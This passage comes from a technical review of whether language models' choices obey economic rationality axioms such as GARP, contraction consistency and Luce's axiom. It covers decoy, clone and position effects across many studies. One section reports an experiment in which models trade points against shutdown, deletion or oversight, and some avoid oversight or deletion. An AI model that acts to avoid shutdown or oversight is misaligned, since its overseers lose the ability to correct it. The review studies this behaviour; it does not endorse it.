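Accuracy within ladders is high partly because the researchers kept only the ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably reproduce. Still, the models recognise the better version when they see two steps side by side, but often fail to act on that difference when comparing each step with something else. Size did not explain the results, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but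 lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

The 59.5 percent figure makes the models look worse than they are. Each curve has six steps that should go up, and it fails if any one of them goes down. If the steps were independent, a model that got about 92 percent of them right would score 59.5 percent. Temperature was also zero, so the ten repetitions of a prompt would mostly have given the same answer, and a changed answer in just one of the two orders could move the probability by up to 50 points.

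The measure can also give a model a higher score than it deserves. A model that always rejected the ladder option would have a flat curve at zero and pass every time. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, but Ajayi and colleagues report that its average curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a significant trend. It may have scored well partly because it responded less to the differences between steps.

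A fall in the curve from 90 to 80 percent is not a preference cycle, although MINT describes such a fall as one, because the model still usually picks the ladder option both times. The fall is still a problem for a random utility model. If every ranking drawn puts the better version above the worse one, the better version must beat any fixed alternative at least as often as the worse one does.

Every menu in the study still had two options. A menu with two steps of a ladder and the fixed alternative would test for a decoy effect, because the lower step is clearly worse than the higher one but not clearly worse than the alternative.

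### Three options that never change

A test with three options still cannot detect menu-dependent choice if every question offers the same three. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, reduced computing power or restricted capabilities. In a sixth, choosing 2 also brought free time. They varied the size of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times.

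The size had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues judged that only five combinations showed meaningful coherence, and found no trade-off in 26. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the three points at any stated risk of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only when the risk reached about 50 percent.

But the absence of a trade-off is weak evidence of incoherence. A model that takes three points whatever the penalty has a consistent preference, and the prompt included an instruction to maximise points.

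Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided penalties only to stay able to earn points later. When they told GPT-4o that it was playing the final round, it began to avoid oversight at a level of about 3.8 instead of 7.3. This is hard to explain as a strategy for earning points in later rounds.

In the five penalty scenarios, option 1 was a decoy that was always available. It is strictly worse than option 2, since neither brings a penalty and 2 earns more points, but it isn't clearly worse than option 3, which does bring a penalty. Its presence could therefore have made 2, the choice that avoids shutdown or oversight, more attractive. Repeating the game with only 2 and 3 would test this.

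### Budget tests

A standard way to test choices from larger menus in economics is to give the chooser a budget and a set of prices. The menu is every combination of goods, or bundle, that the chooser can afford, so changing the prices changes the menu.

Buying one bundle when another was affordable reveals that the first is at least as good. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out contradictions between these comparisons. In symbols, let xₜ be the bundle chosen at prices pₜ:

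If a chain of these comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ, then pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ.

In words, the chooser must never have bought xₛ when xₜ would have cost less. Suppose a chooser has $12 to spend on food and books:

| Price of food | Price of books | Choice | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 2 food, 5 books | $9 |
| $2 | $1 | 5 food, 2 books | $9 |

Each time, the chooser could have bought the other bundle and had $3 left over. The choices violate GARP, because each bundle appears better than the other.

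The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious the violations are. It is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear if we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs at most e times what the chooser spent. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75. A score of 1 normally means the choices satisfy GARP. The exception is when a violation depends on a bundle that costs exactly the whole budget, but *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this.

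Budget tests can detect some menu dependence, as the example shows, but α rarely applies to their menus, even when one budget lies entirely inside another. A chooser that spends all its money will usually pick a bundle from the larger budget that it can't afford on the smaller one. The test therefore relies mostly on budgets that overlap without either containing the other. Every budget also includes bundles that are worse than others in all respects, so we can't compare a menu that has such options with one that doesn't. Changing a price also doesn't add a clone or a forbidden action to the menu.

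Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tests about risk, time, other people and food in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). Andrews reports that the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is long out of date and each budget covered only two goods. With two goods, the weak axiom already rules out longer cycles. Using more goods would allow longer cycles, but for a fixed number of budgets it would also make GARP easier to satisfy by chance.

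Later evidence of consistency is weaker. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) adapted the method to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each of 39 models faced 161 menus, each with 100 combinations of answers drawn at random from those that a budget-like constraint allowed. Seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated random choosers, compared with about two expected by chance. The random draws may have left out answers a consistent model would have chosen, so the test could underestimate consistency. The draws also change almost every option from one menu to the next, which makes the study a poor test of how removing options affects choice.

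Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced how well its choices satisfied GARP.

### What a complete set of axioms establishes

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. Results of this form are called representation theorems, and Andrews argues that they are a good basis for evaluating AI systems. A developer can generate choice problems, record the model's answers and measure the violations without knowing any correct answers. If the answers satisfy GARP, no other test of the same data can show that the model failed to maximise some utility function.

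The theorem doesn't identify which utility function the model maximises, or show whether it is a good one. If models are asked to divide money between a hospital and their own developer at various prices, a model that always gives everything to the hospital will satisfy GARP, and so will one that always gives everything to its developer. Many different utility functions can also fit the same finite set of choices. Satisfying GARP also neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning, as *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* points out. It reports that worms choose food as if maximising utility.

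Andrews suggests that developers could also penalise violations during training. He acknowledges that the choice of axioms matters, because some rule out behaviour that may be desirable, such as caution when probabilities are unknown. A penalty based on GARP raises the same concern, because it would push the agents described earlier, which leave short and long runs unranked, towards a complete ranking.

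His guarantee also covers only the data collected. A model that passes on every budget tested could still reverse its choice between two listed actions when a third is added. Testing for such reversals would mean offering overlapping menus of different sizes and checking the model's choices against α and β, or against McFadden and Richter's condition if the choices are random. These tests are worth running because language models used as recommenders already choose differently from pairs than from longer menus.

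## Which option language models pick when the menu changes

The most direct test of Sen's conditions on language models uses film recommendations. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay (2026) built scenarios from MovieLens-100K, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings, and gave them to four small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. All four violated each condition at least some of the time.

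| Condition | Violation rates of the four models |
|---|---|
| Contraction consistency (Property α) | 37–65% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Expansion consistency (Property β) | 4–6% |

Upadhyay concludes that the models are much more consistent over pairs than over larger sets. Property β doesn't fit that division, because it also concerns larger sets yet has the lowest rates. The rates are hard to interpret because Upadhyay's abstract doesn't define the four measures, give the menu sizes, or mention shuffling the films or repeating the questions. They could come from models that respond strongly to the menu or from models that are merely noisy.

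### How often a random chooser would fail

Suppose a chooser picks at random from a menu of n options, and we then withdraw one of the options it didn't pick. The original pick is now one of n − 1 options, so a second random pick differs from it with probability

(n − 2) / (n − 1)

If we treat each pick as the only acceptable option, every such change counts as a violation of α. Other tests have different chance levels:

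| Test | Failure rate of a random chooser |
|---|---|
| Picks from the three pairs among three options form a cycle | 25% |
| The pick moves to the other original option when a third joins a pair | 33% |
| The pick changes when an unchosen option leaves a menu of three | 50% |
| The same, for a menu of five | 75% |
| The same, for a menu of ten | 89% |

Upadhyay's α violation rates of 37 to 65 percent would be around chance if the menus had three films, but even the worst model would be well below chance if they had ten. Part of the gap between α and transitivity comes from the tests themselves, because random choices satisfy transitivity more often. With ten films, the α rates would be 42 to 73 percent of their chance level, while the transitivity rates are 20 to 52 percent of theirs. The chance level for transitivity rises to 50 percent if the test counts only cases where the first two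 picks form a chain, as Buchanan and Foster do.

The low rates of β violations, 4 to 6 percent, might mean that β rarely applied rather than that the models were consistent. A model can't violate β if it names only one film per menu. If it always names its top two, it can violate β even with a perfectly consistent ranking. Suppose such a model recommends the best two of three films, and we add a fourth. Half the time the new film ranks in the top two and displaces one of the earlier recommendations, but β requires both to stay or both to go.

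Tied favourites can also produce apparent violations of α, because a chooser who tosses a coin between two of them will switch half the time when we withdraw a third option. Apparent violations can occur without ties too. Suppose a chooser follows Luce's axiom and chooses among three films, picking them 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time. If we withdraw one of the two unchosen films at random and ask again, the chooser's pick changes 31 percent of the time, even though the menu has no effect on the chooser's preferences.

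### Position in the list

Deleting an option usually moves others up the list, so a preference for certain positions can look like menu dependence or hide it. A model that always picks the first option will never switch if the experimenter deletes an unchosen option and keeps the rest in order. If the experimenter also reshuffles the remaining options, the same model will switch as often as a random chooser.

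Position bias seems to get stronger as lists get longer. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' picks shifted towards earlier options as the number of options grew. Numbering the options in reverse didn't change this, so the shift was caused by position rather than a preference for low numbers. When the researchers moved the correct answer around and kept the wrong answers fixed, the models' predictions followed it less closely on longer lists. A model might therefore change its pick on a larger menu just because its position bias is stronger.

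*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) measured how often models changed their choices in tests of selection bias, the tendency to favour options for their position or label. On legal questions with four options, the commercial decision model Jev changed about 21 percent of its choices. With 32 options, it changed 68 to 74 percent, and GLM-5.3-Flash changed 97.6 percent. Two random picks from 32 options would differ 97 percent of the time. The larger menus had different questions, which may have been harder, so the increase isn't necessarily due to the number of options.

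One way to reduce the problem is to swap an option instead of deleting one. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which examines language models as judges of written answers, the judge compares A and B once alongside C and once alongside D. Both menus are the same length, and A and B keep the same places. If the judge picks A from the first menu and B from the second, it violates the weak axiom but not α, which applies only when one menu contains the other.

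### An agent screening job applicants

PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package that tests choices, describes a benchmark of office decisions run on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. The benchmark covered 50 cases from five kinds of work, such as routing customer complaints and screening job applicants, with five possible actions for each kind. Under each of five system prompts, the model picked from all ten pairs of actions and from five of the ten possible triples.

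At temperature zero, all 15 picks fit a single strict ranking in 74 to 92 percent of the combinations of case and prompt, depending on the kind of work. Random picks would fit one about once in 2,000 attempts, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of pairwise picks match a ranking, and each ranking allows only one pick from each triple.

Across the five kinds of work, PrefGraph counted 37 cases where adding a third action reversed the choice between the original two. The full design has 1,250 triples, so about 3 percent produced a reversal. PrefGraph also states that only 150 of the 250 combinations had enough data, which would raise the figure to about 5 percent. Both figures are far below Upadhyay's rates for α, even though a random chooser would often fail on triples. PrefGraph set the temperature to zero for this test, so sampling noise could explain part of the difference.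 Films may also be closer substitutes for each other than office actions are.

PrefGraph attributes many of the reversals to the compromise effect. In one example, a job applicant has five years of Python experience but no computer science degree. The model chooses to arrange a phone screen rather than put the application on hold. When the menu also includes automatic rejection, the model chooses hold, which is now the middle option.

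The order of the options could explain this example equally well. PrefGraph's documentation prints the menus as "hold, phone-screen" and "auto-reject, hold, phone-screen", and the model picks the second item both times. If the prompts used the same order, a habit of picking the second option would produce both answers. The documentation lists the screening actions from harshest to most favourable and doesn't mention shuffling them, so the moderate action may often have been in the middle of the list.

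Some of the apparent violations may occur because the model is following a norm. In severe content-moderation cases, it occasionally refused to pick any mild action. PrefGraph's test counts these refusals as inconsistent, but its documentation reasonably suggests treating them as a hard constraint.

PrefGraph also asked every question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7 and checked whether a random utility model fitted the frequencies. Pass rates were mostly 20 to 30 percentage points lower than at temperature zero. Only 8 to 12 percent of menus produced mixed answers, and PrefGraph concludes that the inconsistency is structural rather than noise. That is convincing where the model gives one answer all 20 times on a pair and the opposite answer all 20 times on a triple, but less so for menus with mixed answers, since small samples can break regularity by chance.

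### Decoys

Most early experiments that added an option to a language model's menu borrowed the decoy design from marketing research. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) offered models two frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. They then added a decoy for one of the two, the target, and tested every order of the options. The score was the share of answers naming the target with the decoy present minus the share without it.

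| Model | Score when the target is the expensive product | Score when the target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 |

A positive score points to a violation of regularity. Only five of the 14 scores are positive, and two of those are close to zero.

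The negative scores don't establish a reverse decoy effect. A random chooser would pick the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. GPT-3 DaVinci's scores are almost exactly −0.17. Flan-T5's two scores may reflect a general shift towards the cheaper product whenever a third one appears, wherever the decoy is.

Itzhak and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, introduces or strengthens human-like biases. Their decoy results only partly support this. Mistral's score for the expensive target rose from 0.03 to 0.24 after tuning, but T5's fell from 0.02 to −0.18. The researchers also took the tuned models' answers from generated text, whereas for the untuned models they compared the likelihoods of fixed answers, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

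The effect is much clearer in the hiring experiment in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs and told them that two qualifications were equally important. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while another had six and three. The decoy candidate had two and five, which was worse than the first on both counts but better than the second in patient care.

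Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every order of the candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly and collected 600 answers per condition from GPT-4. The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs with GPT-3.5, and for all except the mechanical engineering job with GPT-4. For that job, the effect appeared once they gave the decoy the same degree as the target. Candidates who were worse than both originals had little influence.

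These results violate regularity, so a fixed mixture of personas with different rankings can't explain them. The recruiter's usual choice may not have reversed, though. The effect persisted when the prompt warned against decoys. In GPT-3.5, it was stronger when the decoy had the same gender as the target. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by sending a second, weaker CV under a false identity.

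They also tried adding a candidate who was better than the target but had no work permit. The recruiter still had only two eligible candidates, but adding the third often helped the target, though less consistently than an ordinary decoy did. So an option in the prompt can affect a model's choice even when the model isn't allowed to choose it.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for the similarity, attraction and compromise effects described earlier, and for repulsion, in which adding a decoy makes the similar but better option less likely to be chosen. They found all four, although the patterns differed somewhat from those in people. Context also affected the models when they gave suggestions or listed pros and cons, which is closer to how people use them. The one-page report doesn't give the size of any effect.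 Since the models showed both attraction and repulsion, which are opposites, we can't predict which way a choice will shift just from knowing that a decoy is present.

### Same menu, different wording

Many larger experiments on artificial shoppers keep the same two products on the menu and change something else. These experiments can show that a model is easily influenced, but not that it violates α or regularity.

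In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) ran 140,000 trials on 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam, after reading a sentence that presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter. On average, they chose the premium version more than twice as often after the pleasure cue. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

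Some of these shifts are good service, such as recommending the better jam when the customer says the purchase feels like a reasonable treat. This kind of cue had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248 percent compared with describing the purchase as ordinary. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account is weaker evidence of which jam the customer wants, yet it still raised premium choices by 36 percent.

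*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents based on 17 models chose between two products in a simulated online shop. Over 80,000 trials varied the products' prices, ratings and order, and added claims such as that one product was a best seller. Some of these changes shifted the agents' choices by more than 90 percentage points. The corresponding effects among 30 people were 4 to 10 points. The large effects of price and ratings aren't evidence of irrationality, because choosing the cheaper or better-rated product is sensible if the user hasn't said what matters to them, but it is harder to defend an agent's choice changing with which product it saw first.

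Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influence in money. They added a sales claim to one of two matched products and raised its price until models chose it only half the time. The study ran 113,472 trials with seven models. In six of the cue conditions, models chose the product with the claim at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel the claim's effect in those conditions ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent.

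Decoy experiments have the same limitation. If a model already picks x in almost every trial, a decoy can strengthen its preference for x with little change in its picks. Finding no reversals is therefore more informative when the model is close to undecided between the original options.

Buecheler and colleagues also warn that a model that habitually takes the first option can look indifferent once its results are averaged over both orders. Such a model would also pass the menu tests after averaging. With three products in random order, each would get a third of the choices, which satisfies both regularity and Luce's axiom even though the model's choices don't depend on the products.

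*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a programmable mock store that randomises what an agent sees to measure what causes its choices. Randomly adding or removing products in such a store would test α and regularity in a setting closer to real purchases.

### Tests on models from 2026

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the preferences of the strongest models of late 2026 satisfy α or regularity. The studies that do change the menu mostly use small or old models, while the largest studies of recent models keep the menu fixed. Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reported that the pairwise preferences of the models it tested often conflicted or formed cycles, but cycles were rare in most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested in June 2026.

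Buchanan and Foster come closest to a test of recent models. They had twelve models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, choose between investments. But they measured changes in the odds of each pick rather than in the picks themselves, and the models answered without reasoning first. They report that the shifts in odds show up in the picks only when a model is nearly indifferent between the original two investments. The investment they add is always worse than both, so their experiment doesn't test the kind of decoy that affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the hiring study.

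Questions that have a correct answer give more direct evidence about α. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) studied decision encoders, models that score all the listed options in one pass instead of writing a reply. The models answered each question with the full list of options, then chose between the correct option and each of its rivals separately. In 22 to 38 percent of the errors on the full list, the correct option won every pair. In these cases, the model picked a rival from the full list that it rejected when paired with the correct option, which violates α.

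In the remaining errors, the correct option lost at least one pair, so the model may have ranked a wrong answer first. If a model got a fifth of the questions wrong, violations in which the correct option won every pair would affect about 4 to 8 percent of all questions. The true violation rate could be higher, because a model also violates α when it picks the correct option from the full list but rejects it in one of the pairs. These questions test knowledge rather than preference, so a violation could come from difficulty in comparing many answers at once, even if the model's goals are stable.

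## How added options shift a model's probabilities

A model's probabilities can shift without changing its choice, so counting changed choices misses much of the menu's effect. In the largest study of such shifts, Rajput and colleagues made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial decision model, in October 2026, for about $7. They registered five hypotheses and froze the test items and analysis code before the first measurement, which left little room to fit the analysis to the results.

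Jev classified 2,000 user requests by what the user wanted and 500 news articles by topic. For each text, label A was the correct one and label B was the wrong one that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. The researchers offered Jev A and B alone, and then with a third label, C. Under Luce's choice axiom, adding C would not change the ratio of A's probability to B's.

### Separating a shift from noise

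Rajput and colleagues measured the ratio by its natural logarithm, called the log-odds:

L = ln(P(A) / P(B))

Shifts are measured in nats. A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and a shift of 0.1 nats by about 1.11. Starting from even odds, a shift of half a nat toward A raises its probability from 50 to 62 percent. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and often returns zero, which has no logarithm, so the researchers added 0.005 to both probabilities before taking logarithms.

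The order of the labels could also affect L, so each question was asked with A before B and with B before A, and the two values of L were averaged.

The noise in Jev's probabilities was harder to deal with, because it would make L differ between the menus even if C had no effect. Averaging the differences over many texts would remove the noise, but it would also cancel out real shifts that go in opposite directions on different texts. Squaring the differences first would keep those shifts, but it would also make the noise look like a shift.

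Their solution was to run every menu twice. If ΔL is the measured difference between the menus, the average of ΔL² is the squared real shift plus the noise variance of each menu. The squared difference between two runs of the *same* menu averages twice that menu's noise variance. The researchers could therefore estimate the noise and subtract it:

y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²) / 2

n₃ is the difference between repeated runs of the three-label menu, and n₂ is the same difference for the two-label menu. If the noise is independent from call to call, the average of y estimates the average squared real shift, and its square root gives the typical size of the shift. Suppose the real shift is 0.2 nats on every text and each menu has a noise variance of 0.01. Then ΔL² averages 0.06, and the correction subtracts 0.02. This leaves 0.04, whose square root is the real shift of 0.2. Without the correction, the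 estimate would be 0.245.

### One added label

The main analysis covers 647 contested texts, those on which A and B each received at least 5 percent in the preliminary run. The table gives results for the two sets of user requests, one about banking and one covering a wider range of intents.

| Added label | Typical shift, banking | Typical shift, wider set | Average shift towards the right label | Probability it took, banking |
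|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated domain | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random, from the same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

The noise in these comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. All ten shifts were statistically significant, including those from unrelated labels that Jev almost never chose.

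Adding an unrelated label moved the odds towards A on some texts and towards B on others, so the average shift is much smaller than the typical one. Labels similar to B more consistently drew probability away from B. This is the similarity effect, which works in the opposite direction to the attraction effect. However, these labels were not designed as inferior versions of B, so the study doesn't test the kind of decoy used in the hiring experiment.

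Across all the banking texts, adding a label other than the paraphrase changed the most probable label in 5 to 6 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent between identical calls. The unrelated label received so little probability that nearly all the changes after adding it must be switches between A and B, which violate contraction consistency (Property α). Adding the paraphrase changed the most probable label in 15 percent of cases, but in some of these the paraphrase itself became the most probable label, which Property α allows.

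Replacing the label names with numbers and moving their text into descriptions did not reduce the effect. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed A's average probability by less than 0.0006, so extra text in the request isn't enough to produce the shift. The shift seems to come from how Jev handles the options of a single question.

The study did not test regularity, which can hold even when the odds change.

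### Adding a clone

The paraphrase of B served as a clone. On the 547 contested requests in the main clone test, the average probabilities were as follows (the predictions for the two wrong labels are calculated from the averages):

| | Right label | Original wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Luce's axiom predicts | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
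| Elimination by aspects predicts | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Jev's results fell between the two predictions. The right label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts for an exact clone, but the paraphrase took about a third of the wrong labels' combined share instead of half. A random utility model could come close to these averages if it always ranked the two wordings next to each other, with the original wording ahead of the paraphrase two-thirds of the time.

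The uneven split doesn't necessarily mean that Jev rated the paraphrase as a worse answer. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three decision models five identical copies of a correct option, distinguished only by random names, and rotated their order. The gap between the highest and lowest copies averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset. It was 37 to 79 points for Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which picked the first copy in 76 to 98 percent of their answers. Position also mattered in the Jev study, where the paraphrase shifted the odds between A and B by 0.36 nats when it came last and by 0.57 when it came first.

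### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues then extended the list to up to 255 labels, keeping A and B in the first two places so that their positions could not explain the result. When they padded the list with unrelated labels, the typical shift on contested texts was 0.26 nats at four labels, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When they drew as much of the padding as possible from the same set of labels, the shift reached 0.80.

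A shift of 1 nat would change a probability of 70 percent to 46 or 86 percent, depending on its direction. A business that acts whenever Jev's probability passes a threshold would therefore need to reset the threshold after changing the list of options.

Applying the same correction to every text would not repair the probabilities, because most of the shift varies from text to text. With 255 labels, the unrelated padding moved the log-odds against the right label by 0.31 nats on average. This average accounts for only about a tenth of the mean squared shift (0.31² / 1.02²).

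Accuracy changed much less than the odds. Across all texts in this experiment, it fell from 85.3 to 81.4 percent with unrelated padding and from 85.4 to 83.9 percent with related padding. Many texts were easy enough that the most probable label stayed the same when the odds shifted.

### Scoring options separately or together

How a model computes its scores determines whether the menu can change the odds. Suppose a model gives option i a score zᵢ based only on the text and that option, then applies the softmax. Each option then has a fixed weight, so Luce's axiom holds. If the model processes the whole list before scoring, every score can depend on every option. A language model normally works this way when a prompt lists the answers, because its attention layers combine information from different parts of the text.

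Rajput and colleagues compared Jev with two baselines. The first, Kev-4B, scores each option separately. For the second, they put the whole list of options in a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B-Base and read off the probability of each label. The accuracy figures here cover only contested texts.

| Model | Typical shift from one added label | Accuracy with two labels | Accuracy with 255, unrelated padding |
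|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 nats | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 nats | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 nats | 54.9% | 49.7% |

Kev-4B's odds barely moved when options were added, but this stability was a drawback when the menu contained a paraphrase of an existing option. The paraphrase took probability mostly from the right label, much as Luce's axiom predicts. Kev-4B also lost the most accuracy as the list grew.

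The Qwen result is weaker evidence about architecture. The model scored little better than chance on these pairs, so some of its instability may come from a lack of relevant knowledge.

Jev's position between the baselines suggests that it reads the options together. This is an inference, because Jev's full architecture is proprietary, as *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* points out.

Feng (2026) tested 21 open models in *JevBench* by adding an off-topic option, removing an option, or offering a pair alone. A model passed if the relative probabilities of the options common to both menus stayed within 5 percentage points. Open-Jev-9B, Von and CLM passed every time, while Verdict passed a third of the time. Open-Jev-9B was also 88.4 percent accurate, close to the best model's 89.2 percent, so a model can pass every time without losing much accuracy.

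The tolerance makes the test easier for confident models. A shift of 1 nat lowers a probability of 99 percent only to 97 percent, a change small enough to pass. Rajput and colleagues avoided this problem by concentrating on contested texts.

Shorter menus show how far this stability extends to the model's picks. Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, took a model's probabilities for a full list, kept only the options on a shorter menu, and predicted that the model would pick the one with the highest probability. They report that the predicted accuracy exactly matched Open-Jev's actual accuracy when only the menu changed, and was usually within 4.2 percentage points for the other decision models. But the prediction was off by up to 14.2 points when Kev-0.8B, a smaller relative of Kev-4B, chose again from a short list of the options it had ranked highest. For two generative models that read the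 menu in the prompt, the errors ranged from 1.6 to 15.8 points. Even an exact match in accuracy does not show that every pick was predicted correctly, because gains on some texts can offset losses on others.

Jev itself can give separate scores if it is asked a yes/no question about each label. With up to 128 labels, this kept shifts in the ratio of "yes" probabilities below 0.02 nats. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking one question that listed all the labels. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3 percent instead of 84.9 percent. Reading the labels together may help Jev distinguish similar ones. Open-Jev-9B's accuracy suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from how Jev answers yes/no questions, and that odds can be stable without such a loss.

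### Removing an option

Luce's axiom also predicts that when an option with probability r is removed, each remaining probability should be divided by 1 − r. Munot tested this on lists with several correct options by removing the one the model rated highest. On questions about Wikipedia-style passages, the axiom predicted an average of 80 percent for Jev's next correct option, but Jev gave it 67 percent. On legal cases, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the next correct option 68 percent instead of the predicted 59 percent. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, the average gap between prediction and result ranged from 1 to 13 percentage points, though opposite errors on individual questions can cancel out in these averages.

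Removing an option that a model barely chooses should change almost nothing. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes a different result from work at Google in 2022, which compared language models' answers with those of people in the World Values Survey. One question asked how important family is. Johnson gives these figures to illustrate how the probabilities moved after the removal of "not at all important", which had attracted very little probability:

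| Answer | Full list | Without "not at all important" |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 84% | 75% |
| Not very important | 7% | 15% |

The odds between these two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of almost 0.9 nats. The figures also violate regularity, because "very important" becomes *less* likely when a competing answer is removed. No fixed mixture of personas with different rankings could produce these figures.

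A reasonable respondent might reinterpret the scale after "not at all" is deleted, because "not very important" is now the lowest answer and may have to cover people who would have chosen the deleted one. That could explain why "not very important" gains the deleted answer's small share, but not why it takes probability from "very important". Johnson presents the numbers as what a model "might" do, and the models are long out of date, so the numbers illustrate the problem but don't establish its size in current systems.

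### An output layer that discounts clones

When a model scores options separately, adding copies of one option can change the probabilities of the others, even though the model satisfies Luce's axiom. Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) propose a remedy in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*. They call a model clone-invariant if adding exact copies of an option leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged and splits the option's original probability equally among it and its copies.

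Their output layer estimates how crowded each option is. It compares the vectors that represent the options inside the model, and calculates

cᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ^γ

Sᵢⱼ measures the similarity of options i and j. It is 1 for identical options, including an option compared with itself, and 0 below a chosen threshold. The exponent γ controls how much partial similarity counts. The layer then divides each option's usual softmax weight by its crowd size:

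P(i) ∝ exp(zᵢ / T) / cᵢ

Ahmmed and Tuhin prove that the layer is exactly clone-invariant if the copies have identical vectors and scores and all other pairs of options fall below the similarity threshold. Adding m copies of an option makes the crowd size m + 1. The layer divides each of the m + 1 equal weights by m + 1, so they add up to the original weight and the total for the whole menu stays the same.

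If option A has weight 2 and option B has weight 1, A's probability is 67 percent. Adding two copies of B would lower it to 40 percent under the ordinary softmax, but the new layer keeps it at 67 percent. The theorem also requires that duplicating an option doesn't change the scores, which isn't guaranteed when a model reads the options together.

Ahmmed and Tuhin added five paraphrases of a wrong answer and used 100 questions for each result. The first two models answered the same set of customer requests, while Jeva-4B answered a harder mix of tasks.

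| Model | How it scores options | Accuracy without clones | With five clones | With five clones and the new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD | Separately | 96% | 57% | 74% |
| Laya-421M | Together | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Jeva-4B | Encodes separately, then compares | 32% | 13% | 13% |

The theorem does not explain the Qwen result. When a model scores each option separately, adding exact copies leaves the scores unchanged, so it cannot change which option ranks first. Accuracy must have fallen because some of the paraphrases scored higher than the right answer. The layer helped by reducing the weight of the whole group of paraphrases.

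To improve Laya's accuracy with clones, the researchers prevented its options from influencing one another and trained some additional parameters. Accuracy with five clones rose from 56 to 74 percent, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Accuracy without clones fell from 88 to 78 percent, but the researchers restored it to 88 by using the modified model only when the options looked alike. On banking questions from a different dataset, the gain with clones was only 3 points.

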